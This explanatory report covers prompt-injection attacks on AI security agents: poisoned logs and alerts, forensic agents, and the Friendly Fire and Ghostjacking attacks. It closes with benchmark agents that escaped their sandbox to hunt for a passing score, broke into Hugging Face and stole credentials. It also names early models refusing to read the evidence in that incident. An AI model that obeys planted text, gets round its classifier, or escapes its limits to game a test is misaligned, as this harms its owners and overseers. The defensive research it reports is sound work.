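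The attacker didn't adapt to the form either, so the low rates for prompt A are evidence about an attacker who has not seen it. Someone who knew the form's fields could write text that asked for a correctly completed form with a false verdict. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product ships with the same prompts for every customer, so an attacker can study a copy. A criminal group at RAND's OC3 level could easily do this.

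### Which defence stops which outcome

Nakajima recommends combining least privilege, strict output formats and human review. Least privilege has the clearest effect. The exploit demonstrations assumed that the agent had an administrator's permissions, but most forensic work needs only Velociraptor's investigator role. An investigator can collect evidence from computers but can't use queries that run arbitrary commands or queries that run on the server. The demonstrated takeovers and data theft all relied on one of these two kinds of query, so the role blocks them.

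It does nothing about hidden evidence or false blame, because these only require the agent to read a task and write an answer, which is its job.

Glama's *Velociraptor MCP*, a page about one public connecting program, gives set-up instructions that create an account with the administrator role. Velociraptor's developers advise against giving such accounts this role, which they describe as "effectively root on your entire server", meaning unlimited control of it. The program does keep some dangerous tools off by default, including those for killing processes and isolating machines.

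The investigator role has also had security flaws. In June 2025, Velociraptor (2025) disclosed that investigators could change a client's configuration, which could let them run arbitrary commands and take over the computer. Velociraptor's *CVE-2026-19583* (2026), published in August, describes a more serious flaw, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. A user with the investigator role could schedule restricted queries, including the Linux command query that Nakajima's agent had used to spread. The attacker had to add a monitoring query in Velociraptor's graphical interface, which an agent with a short list of tools might not have been able to do. The developers have fixed both flaws.

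These flaws partly reflect Velociraptor's history. *Security Advisories fixed in release 0.77.3* explains that the tool began as one for small, trusted teams and gained controls on individual users later. Its threat model still assumes that users are trustworthy. A deceived agent breaks that assumption because it logs in with a valid account and then follows an intruder's orders. Even with the investigator role, the agent can read every result its organisation has collected, so whoever connects it to other tools has to consider where those tools could send the data.

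Human review can help with all three outcomes, but its value depends on what the reviewer checks and when. Nakajima suggests checking whether the response has the required format, contains suspicious commands, and stays within the expected scope. A false report that a computer is clean could pass all three checks. To catch it, the reviewer has to look at the original tasks, or at least compare the answer with a conventional program's list of unusual ones, which takes back some of the time the agent saved. For the exploit outcome, the review has to happen at an approval gate before the agent acts, because the attacker's program may already have run by the time a person reads the response.

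Of the three defences, only strict formats have measured results, and those results cover only hidden evidence. A strict format may well also make it harder for an attacker to get a harmless item blamed, but it has a field for reasons, and the attacker could supply them.

### How far the results reach

The Black Hat abstract presents the problem as a class of risks that arises whenever someone connects forensic tools to autonomous agents. The explanation for the attack supports this, since only the commands in the exploit demonstrations are specific to Velociraptor. The measurements are much narrower, covering one tool, one kind of record and one version of the hiding attack. Nakajima also demonstrated the other two outcomes and the use of text in web headers, but did not measure how often these succeed.

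Two of the four measured models are open-weight, and the other two are light versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Stronger models have since replaced all four and could have quite different rates. But organisations that need to keep evidence in-house can't always use the strongest model, so results for open-weight models are more relevant to a forensic agent than to a shopping assistant.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals data from Macs. The researchers attribute it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Instead of a single passage like Skynet's, the program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, full disks and failed operations. Their layout imitates the markers that an AI triage tool might use to separate a malware sample from the tool's instructions, much as Nakajima's text imitated the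 end of a JSON result.

The fake messages are meant to make the AI tool give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. That doesn't quite fit any of Nakajima's three outcomes, because the analyst would get no answer instead of a wrong one. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON security conference, lists such denial of analysis separately from suppressed detections, decoy investigations and misused tools. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether Gaslight's messages worked on any model.

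## Attacks hidden in logs and security alerts

Nakajima's attacker had to break into a computer before planting text on it. Getting text into a log is often much easier, because servers record what strangers send them, including rejected requests.

### What an outsider can write

A web browser sends the address of the requested page and a "user agent", a short description of the browser and the computer it runs on. Web servers usually log both, and the visitor can replace either with any text. A failed login leaves a record of the attempted username, even if no such user exists. A DNS query, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, contains whatever name the sender asked for. *Poisoning the Watchtower* treats all these fields, along with the contents of web requests, as under the attacker's control.

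LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes tests in which a consultant at the security company hid instructions in user agents, web addresses and attempted usernames. AI summaries of the logs then gave a false source for the connection, so an analyst who relied on them might have blocked the wrong address. The consultant had read that Windows limited usernames to 20 characters, but the record of a failed login kept all 120 that the consultant entered, plus another 120 in the domain field. Text in those two fields led a model to blame the failed login on an unrelated payroll computer. According to LevelBlue, Microsoft decided that the long fields didn't need an immediate fix. The consultant showed only one response per test, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

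*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes a program that automatically searches for the fields a company logs, so the attacker doesn't need to know them beforehand. The program sends malformed requests to the public parts of a system, because software often logs an error together with the input that caused it. The attacker can also influence when the AI tool reads the logged input. In the paper's example, a hundred requests for a nonexistent page set off an alert, which starts the tool.

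Malicious text in a log or alert still has to reach the model to work. Seymour, of Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that make it into a working SIEM, then tested whether text in them reached and influenced the AI agents. A test that doesn't check whether the text reaches the model can make a tool look safer than it is. In two of the conditions that the Emerging Evaluations Project tested, the attack never worked because the search step never passed the poisoned entry to the model, so those results don't show that the models could resist it.

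### Why defenders can't simply delete it

Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that removes outsiders' text from telemetry, and it blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at its job of repairing faulty IT systems. Text from outsiders seldom matters in that work, but in a security investigation it may be the evidence. For example, the commands that someone tried to inject into a database may appear only in a web address, and DNS queries can carry stolen data out of a network.

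Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, measured how much filtering reduces the useful evidence that models recover. They gave poisoned evidence to four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked for the indicators of compromise, such as domain names, that defenders use to search for the same attacker elsewhere. Without a filter, the models recovered 62% to 99% of the indicators. With a filter designed to protect summaries from injected text, they recovered 51% to 75%. When the researchers instead kept possible indicators and recorded where each came from, the models recovered at least 94%.

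Filtering also made triage worse. When the researchers only removed text that looked like instructions, all four models gave the wrong severity to more of the attacked alerts, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 53% to 73%. Those figures include alerts that the model would have misjudged anyway. The rise is from 22% to 30% if we count only alerts that it judged correctly without the attack. Each figure comes from just 64 alerts, but errors increased for every model.

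Dai and Guerra-Manzanares got much better results by adding fixed rules that could overrule the model, such as one that marks any alert about a misused administrator account as critical. With both the rules and the filter, the share of wrong severities fell to between 5% and 13%. They wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of incident in their tests, so a SOC would have to write its own, and an unfamiliar attack might match none of them.

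*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes that the final report should quote planted text word for word, since leaving out evidence is itself a failure. A test should record separately whether the model acted on the text and whether it used a tool that nobody intended it to use.

### Wrong verdicts

Even a model that can only write reports can cause two of the harms on Seymour's list, suppressed detections and decoy investigations, because both come from wrong verdicts.

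*Poisoning the Watchtower* measured wrong verdicts by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini in 48 combinations of four attacks, four levels of defence and three tasks: labelling a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. Each combination used 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as database intrusions. The researchers added text to those 120.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled as harmless, and orders disguised as encoded data failed at every task. These failures show that the model could recognise the underlying attacks. But injected text often succeeded when it was written as if by someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator who had already approved the entry. Forging the end of the log and adding a false verdict after it also worked. The table gives the success rates of these two methods.

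| Defence | False authority: label | False authority: summary | Forged ending: label | Forged ending: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 17% | 96% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 44% | 17% | 75% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Marked fields and a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 24% | 16% | 38% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable because they could mislead without stating anything false. With no defence, the forged ending never made the model explicitly call an attack benign, but in 96% of cases the summary omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. An automated check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

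Limiting the model to a fixed choice of answers was the strongest defence on average, but the forged ending still succeeded in 38% of summaries. The model could no longer write free text, but it could still choose the wrong prepared answer. For labels, the fixed choice was less effective against false authority than only marking the fields. A strict form worked far better in the Velociraptor experiment, though the form may not have been the only reason.

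Across all attacks and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the fixed choice. These averages understate the danger because half of the attacks they include hardly ever worked. A capable attacker would choose false authority or forged endings, for which the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The study contains a warning about this. Its researchers also built a simple simulator based on earlier publications, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier. The real figure was zero. Newer models may likewise have learned to resist false authority, while other methods work on them.

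Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial models in July on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them poisoned. Some attacks hid activity, while others created false alarms, extracted information or took over the model's answer. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. The researchers also split an instruction across several entries, so that each fragment would look harmless to a filter that examined one entry at a time. In 76.4% of these cases, the model combined the fragments and the attack succeeded.

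Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filtering, firmer instructions to the model and output checks. Together these reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still got through. That is a large improvement, but an outsider can send another poisoned request with almost no effort. A low attack success rate also doesn't show that the defended model still analyses logs well, which is a concern when one of the defences is a filter.

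### Agents that run commands

The other kind of experiment gives the model tools. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that investigate faults in cloud systems and can run commands to repair them. The benchmark places 42 pieces of text in realistic logs and error reports. Of these, 32 contain planted commands and ten are harmless controls. Shah tried each one five times on eight models. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

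The table shows how often each model tried to run the exact planted command, how often it tried any dangerous command, and how often it detected the attack. The last column gives the rate of dangerous commands on the harmless controls.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
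| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Much of the difference comes from how a model treats an instruction it finds in a log. Llama tended to carry out whatever it read, and it ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless logs, some of which only described repairs already made. Devstral justified one planted command on the grounds that the log documented the solution. In five trials of each attack, GPT-4o always refused an obvious one but always complied with one that cited a made-up company procedure.

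The two Claude models noticed most of the attacks, but noticing an attack didn't always stop them from doing harm. Sonnet never ran a planted command, yet in 19.4% of trials it came up with a different dangerous command. It never did this on harmless logs, so the planted text probably had some influence. Opus, by contrast, ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on poisoned ones. Gemini once recognised an attack, removed the address where the command would have sent stolen data, and then ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

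The analyst's instructions also affected how often agents ran planted commands. When Shah told the agents to report findings and not carry out repairs, the rate fell to 1.9% or less for every model except Llama, which still ran the commands in 30% of trials. A SOC that wants its agent to contain intruders can't use that instruction, but it can keep the agent that reads logs separate from the one that acts.

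Commercial prompt-injection detectors gave little protection. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, though both recognised the same text outside a log. Shah thinks the timestamps and error messages around an attack make it look like ordinary operational text. In reply to Shah's report, Google said that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a simple rule-based filter did only a little better, stopping 3 of 20 injections in SIEM alerts.

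An attacker can also plant false explanations of errors, each with a plausible repair, instead of giving orders, as Pasquini and colleagues did. In their example, the planted text suggests that going back to an old version of the database software would solve a compatibility problem, but that version has a known flaw that lets the attacker in. A person who has to approve the repair might accept it too, because it resembles ordinary maintenance.

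### A blocked request that took over a domain

On 9 August 2026, researchers from the Israeli company Tenet Security presented an attack they call Ghostjacking at DEF CON 34. It used Cloudflare's web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks. Cloudflare's network carries about a fifth of web traffic.

SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an attack in which Tenet sent a request that the firewall was certain to block. The firewall correctly blocked it and logged its user agent, which contained text disguised as a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS records. These records direct web and email traffic to the right servers. An AI agent reviewed the log and changed the records to fix the supposed problem, which let Tenet redirect the traffic to its own domain. The agent then reported the problem as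 solved. The attack worked only because the agent had permission both to read the firewall's log and to change the records.

Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so an alarming figure helps its business. Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* gives the number of trials. Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never ran a planted command in Shah's tests.

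Both results could be right. Shah used a fixed set of texts and counted only exact copies of the planted commands, while Tenet built an attack for one set-up and asked for a change that looked like a repair. In a laboratory test, Tenet also had one AI agent write an attack on another, and it says each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept. A good score against fixed texts is therefore weak evidence that a tool will resist an attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it.

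The other two demonstrations required a key that the victim had left exposed. Datadog, which monitors software, issues keys that let websites send it error reports, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them in public. An attacker can use one to submit a fake urgent alert. When Tenet did so, Claude Code ran the attacker's program and gave away passwords for cloud services. Tenet also sent a fake error report with a false solution to Sentry, which tracks software errors. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, adopted the solution as its conclusion, which made it look more reliable, and a coding agent then trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code.

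Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This figure seems to be based on how many of them use Cloudflare or Datadog, but a company is exposed only if it also connects an agent that can read the poisoned data and act on it. Tenet identified 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500, and there may be others it couldn't see.

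Tenet reported the attacks to the three companies in June. It says they fixed what they could and acknowledge that they can't close the underlying gap themselves. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. The companies' position is reasonable, at least for the firewall, because investigators need an accurate record of what it blocked and Cloudflare doesn't control what a customer's agent may do after reading that record. Services can do more about exposed keys, by limiting what someone holding one may submit.

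### Denial of analysis

Gaslight's fake error messages appear designed to stop an AI tool from finishing its analysis. Defenders have a better chance against this kind of attack, called denial of analysis, than against one that produces a false verdict, because an analyst can notice that an answer is missing. But if hundreds of alerts are waiting, an unfinished analysis may just go to the back of the queue.

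Decoys can have the same effect by using up an agent's time or budget. *AgentLSD* (2026) studied agents in hacking contests, where the aim is to find a hidden string of text called a flag. An automatic checker rejects false flags, but an agent may still spend its budget chasing them. In a SOC, planted passwords or fake signs of a break-in could similarly waste an investigation's time or budget. Forged records that an incident is over could instead lead an agent to a wrong verdict by making it close the case early.

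*AgentLSD* suggests limiting how long an agent pursues an idea without finding supporting evidence, and requiring independent evidence before the agent accepts that a problem is solved. The paper doesn't test either measure, and its contest results may not carry over to real investigations. A simpler precaution is to send every analysis that fails or runs out of time to a person, with the original alert attached. An attacker could exploit this by making more analyses fail than people can review.

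### Training an assistant to resist

Filters can remove evidence and detectors can miss attacks, so the remaining option is a model that can read hostile text without obeying it. In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried to train such a model for security work. They began with written principles, such as never running commands found in evidence and never playing down a threat because the evidence contains instructions to do so. They then trained the model on answers corrected to fit these principles.

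The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, training the model on pairs of good and bad answers to the same poisoned material to make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. Further training made known unsafe answers less likely, and a separate step cleaned the input.

In the reported results, the average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 4.3%, and the rate for poisoned logs fell from 87.3% to 4.2%. Accuracy on harmless material rose from 91.5% to 95.1%, whereas a filter that rejected unusual text reduced it to 75.0%. This drop supports the case against relying on filters.

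A SOC may not see the same improvement, for several reasons. Ali and colleagues don't name the model they started with, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work. They also give 51,750 as both the number of answer pairs used in training and the number of attacks used in the main test. If the two sets overlap, the model may have partly learned the test. The success rate on kinds of attack left out of training was 7.9%, which is probably a better guide. But those attacks used methods such as role-play and encoded text, and the researchers don't report how many arrived in logs.

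The paper's measure of resistance to adaptive attacks has a different weakness, because a well-worded report that missed an intrusion might score highly. The measure compares numerical representations of meaning to score how closely an answer resembles the written principles. This score stayed above 0.92 out of 1 under the strongest attacks. The training also penalises answers that contain dangerous commands, although an analyst may need to see the exact command an intruder used.

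A fairer test would run the finished model on new logs and let attackers practise against it first. It would count both successful attacks and evidence missing from the reports.

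## Friendly Fire: security reviewers that ran the attacker's code

Incident responders may need to check whether someone has tampered with a library (a package of ready-made code) that their organisation uses. Coding agents do this quickly, and they usually have permission to run commands because testing software means running some of it. On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research institute that is often critical of AI companies, published Friendly Fire, an attack on this kind of review. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked two widely used agents to check a library for security problems, and the agents ran a malicious program that the researchers had hidden in it.

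### A request to check a library

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Milanov and Khlaaf installed both on Linux without plugins, custom settings or connections to other tools. According to the AI Now Institute's report, they tested four releases of Claude Code, from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8). They tested one release of Codex, 0.142.4, with GPT-5.5.

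Users can make these agents ask before every action or let them run anything. The researchers chose a setting in between, which Anthropic calls auto mode and OpenAI calls auto-review. An AI classifier approves commands it rates as safe and holds back those it rates as risky, so users can leave a long task running unattended. Both companies present the setting as safer than unrestricted access. It was optional in both products in July (The Hacker News, 2026), so the attack threatened only people who had turned it on.

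The library was geopy, which Python programmers use to look up map coordinates. The researchers picked it only as an example. They added a few files to a copy of it, including a malicious program that nothing in geopy used, and told the agent in one plain sentence to test the project's security. The agent ran the program without asking anyone, which amounts to remote code execution on the user's machine.

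Milanov and Khlaaf considered two kinds of attacker. The first is a library's own maintainer, who might plant the files. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, had recently hidden an instruction telling AI agents to delete code, which Claude Code noticed and refused to follow. The second is an outsider who might break into a popular library and publish a malicious update, as attackers have done several times this year. If a company has an agent check every update automatically, the check itself would trigger the attack, possibly with no developer watching.

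### Why the program looked safe

The library's documentation described a script as the project's usual security check. The script named several well-known security tools but also launched the hidden program. Because the researchers expected Claude Code to inspect the program before running it, they put harmless source code beside it and made the program look like the compiled version of that code. The agent read the documentation, inspected the files and concluded that running the script was part of the review.

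The text in these files was worded to fit the agent's task, like the more successful injections in Barnes's simulator, and it contained no alarming instructions.

The classifier was supposed to catch what the agent missed, but the same disguise worked on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* attributes the mistake to the familiar tool names, the matching source code and the documentation, which together made the command look routine, as it would have been in a legitimate project. Coding agents run projects' own test scripts all the time, and a classifier that blocked them all would make the agents much less useful. To tell this script from a harmless one, the classifier would have to determine what the compiled program does, which is hard without running it.

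An attacker can also use a model's responses to refine an attack. The AI Now Institute notes that the responses reveal which parts of the attack look suspicious, so the attacker can change them and try again.

Earlier attacks on coding agents had often used configuration files. Anthropic had released three patches against that method in six months, and Claude Code also asks users whether they trust a folder before it accepts the folder's settings. Friendly Fire needed only an ordinary documentation file, which nearly every project has and which triggers no warning. The researchers also got variants to work using the files where projects keep standing instructions for AI agents.

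### One attack, four models

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This matters because someone who poisons a public library can't know which agent its users will choose. If the attack worked on only one product, customers could switch to another or wait for an update. Its success against two companies' models suggests a shared weakness, although four models and one library are a small sample.

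The newer models noticed more but still ran the program. The AI Now Institute reports that Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised that the added files didn't belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. A suspicious user wouldn't necessarily have learned of the injection by asking, since Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both failed to find it when the researchers asked whether there was one.

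The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give neither the number of trials nor a success rate, and they warn that results may vary between runs. They stopped once their program had run, without escaping from a sandbox, gaining higher privileges or moving to another machine. In July, The Hacker News knew of no real attacker who had used the method.

Other settings may well block the attack, and Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings do. That is plausible, because auto-review decides on requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as those to run a command with more permissions than the sandbox allows. With auto-review off, the user would at least see the request, though a user who trusted the documentation might approve it.

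There is better evidence that agents inside companies run unvetted code. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who registered unclaimed package names they had found in documentation. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one of their packages. A few dozen more responses followed, and the researchers traced installations to agents including Claude and Codex.

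### The case against agents in cyber defence

Milanov and Khlaaf argue that the problem lies in using agents for defence at all, rather than in one setting that users should avoid.

Their argument starts from the same point as David C's, that a language model has no separate channel for instructions. The researchers believe that no model update can fix this. A developer can train a model to refuse known tricks, but an attacker can disguise a harmful program in endless ways and needs only one that works. Defensive work constantly exposes the agent to this weakness, because it consists largely of reading material from people the defender has no reason to trust. To do more than comment on the code, the agent must also be able to run commands. An attacker therefore needs no access beyond what the agent must have to do its job.

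The researchers think the usual safeguards don't make the agent safe. Sandboxes have flaws, including two disclosed this year in Claude Code's sandbox, and an attacker already running code inside one can look for a way out. Asking a person to approve every command removes the automation that made the agent useful. Busy people also stop reading what they approve, and staff without security training wouldn't recognise the warning signs. In a power grid or a military network, a single failure could do serious harm.

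The AI Now Institute's policy brief therefore advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, while governments are encouraging them to. Its detailed recommendation, which is almost as strict, rejects any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security decisions. The output condition would rule out even the hospital's summariser, which can't change anything. That condition isn't unreasonable, given that Nakajima's forensic agent hid an intruder's scheduled task without running a harmful command.

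Friendly Fire shows that an agent with command access, no effective isolation and only a classifier to restrain it can endanger its owner. It gives much weaker support to the advice to keep agents out of cyber defence altogether. That advice depends on whether a well-isolated agent would still do more harm than good, which the paper doesn't test.

### What the companies and other experts answered

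Anthropic and OpenAI seem not to have responded publicly to Friendly Fire. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reports that neither company had replied to its questions by the time of publication. The researchers had told both companies about the attack, even though it fell outside their rules for reporting security flaws. The Hacker News warned readers not to wait for a patch, because the weakness lay in the design and was not specific to the versions the researchers tested.

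Anthropic's position became clearer in August, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a related attack. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how Claude Code, using the newer Opus 5 in auto mode, ran an attacker's code after being asked to summarise a web page. Rehberger tried three variants five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80%. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company regards auto mode as a convenience that relies on a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security.

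This concedes a good deal to the AI Now Institute. Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier will stop a determined attacker, so other protection is needed, and Rehberger thinks it should come from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. Yet Anthropic had made auto mode the default in mid-August, so a risk that users had to opt into in July now applies to anyone who keeps the default settings. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, also points out that the company has made bold claims about the mode's effectiveness. Those claims are hard to reconcile with its reply to Rehberger.

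Willison accepts a reader's objection that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the website. Instead of running the attacker's program, the model wrote a replacement, which accidentally loaded another of the attacker's files. Even a model that could separate data from instructions perfectly might have made the same mistake. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Isolation looks more valuable after this attack, since it can limit the damage however the attacker's code came to run.

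Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disagrees with AI Now on a different point, whether a useful defensive agent must handle untrusted data, run commands and have access to sensitive systems all at once. Mahammadli told Infosecurity Magazine that the weakness is, as AI Now says, a property of how these systems handle language, and that training won't remove it. But Mahammadli attributes the danger to giving one process all three powers with only a classifier as a guard, and wants them kept apart.

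For code review, Mahammadli seems to be right. An agent can read a library without holding the company's passwords, and it can run tests on a machine that the company erases afterwards. Milanov and Khlaaf would answer that restrictions make agents less useful and that sandboxes leak. Both are true, but a restricted reviewer may still be worth having if it finds enough flaws.

### What AI reviewers have found and helped to fix

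OpenAI promotes Codex for this work through Daybreak and Patch the Planet, two programmes it announced in June. Patch the Planet helps open-source maintainers. According to an ITPro headline, OpenAI says a newer model found thousands of flaws in Linux. Anthropic has published more detailed figures for Project Glasswing, which began in April and gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software.

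Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Customers of Claude Security, a separate tool for checking a company's own code, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

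Progress has been slower in open-source projects, where volunteers often have to make the repairs. The table combines figures from Anthropic's May update, from a post that quoted its public dashboard at the time (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and from the dashboard in November (Anthropic (2026)).

| Open-source flaws | May 2026 | November 2026 |
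|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from about 6% to 12%. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates by November and judged 94.2% to be real. That percentage makes the results look slightly better than they are, because Anthropic includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers may never fix. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

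VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 1,654 marked as duplicates. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

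Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this criticism with Anthropic's numbers and found it only partly correct. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes, while VulnCheck counts 217, and neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck also emphasizes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, but a low number is not a sign of failure, because the purpose of finding flaws early is to fix them before anyone exploits them.

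The results from curl are more troubling, because a maintainer who spends a day on weak reports has less time for serious ones. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the bottleneck. The work has still led to fixes that matter to many users. Anthropic's update describes a flaw, since patched, in the encryption library wolfSSL that could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026) reports that some of Claude's findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

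### Whose code the agent is reading

Anthropic argues that defenders should hurry to repair flaws before attackers find them, because other companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. The AI Now Institute also disputes this premise, calling the claims about AI's offensive power unsubstantiated, so it sees little reason to accept the risks of defensive agents. This part of its argument is much weaker now, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results in the Zero Energy test. If attackers can rent such models, defenders also take a risk by not using them.

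The repairs don't refute Friendly Fire, however. They show that agents are good at finding genuine flaws, but they provide little evidence of how agents cope with a library built to deceive them. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the customers of Claude Security were mostly checking their own code, where they had little reason to expect a trap. Anthropic's scans of open-source projects are closer to what Milanov and Khlaaf tested, since strangers write that code, but the May update doesn't explain how Anthropic isolates the scanning agents.

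A company that has just discovered a break-in can't assume its own code is safer than anyone else's. The intruder may have had weeks to edit the company's repositories, including the documentation and test scripts that an agent would read first. Responders should treat that code as untrusted and keep the agent off any machine that holds passwords or can reach the rest of the network. The Hacker News suggests watching for an agent that runs a program only because the documentation recommended it. Responders could compare the documentation with a copy from before the break-in, and check who added the recommendation and when.

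## Hugging Face, July 2026: investigating an AI attacker with AI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with AI. The first models the team tried refused to read the evidence, a failure that had nothing to do with deception.

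### How the agents got in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The test ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, reached the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might store material about the test.

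Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. The agents uploaded datasets built to make those servers reveal files and then run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Corrections to the first reports

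The disclosure of 16 July described a single autonomous agent system that spread through Hugging Face's servers over a weekend. The company didn't yet know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes its totals of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day.

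| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through servers and the network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

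About two-thirds of the actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, so the first account was right about the busiest part. The agents spent the earlier days preparing outside Hugging Face and were inside its systems for about two and a half days.

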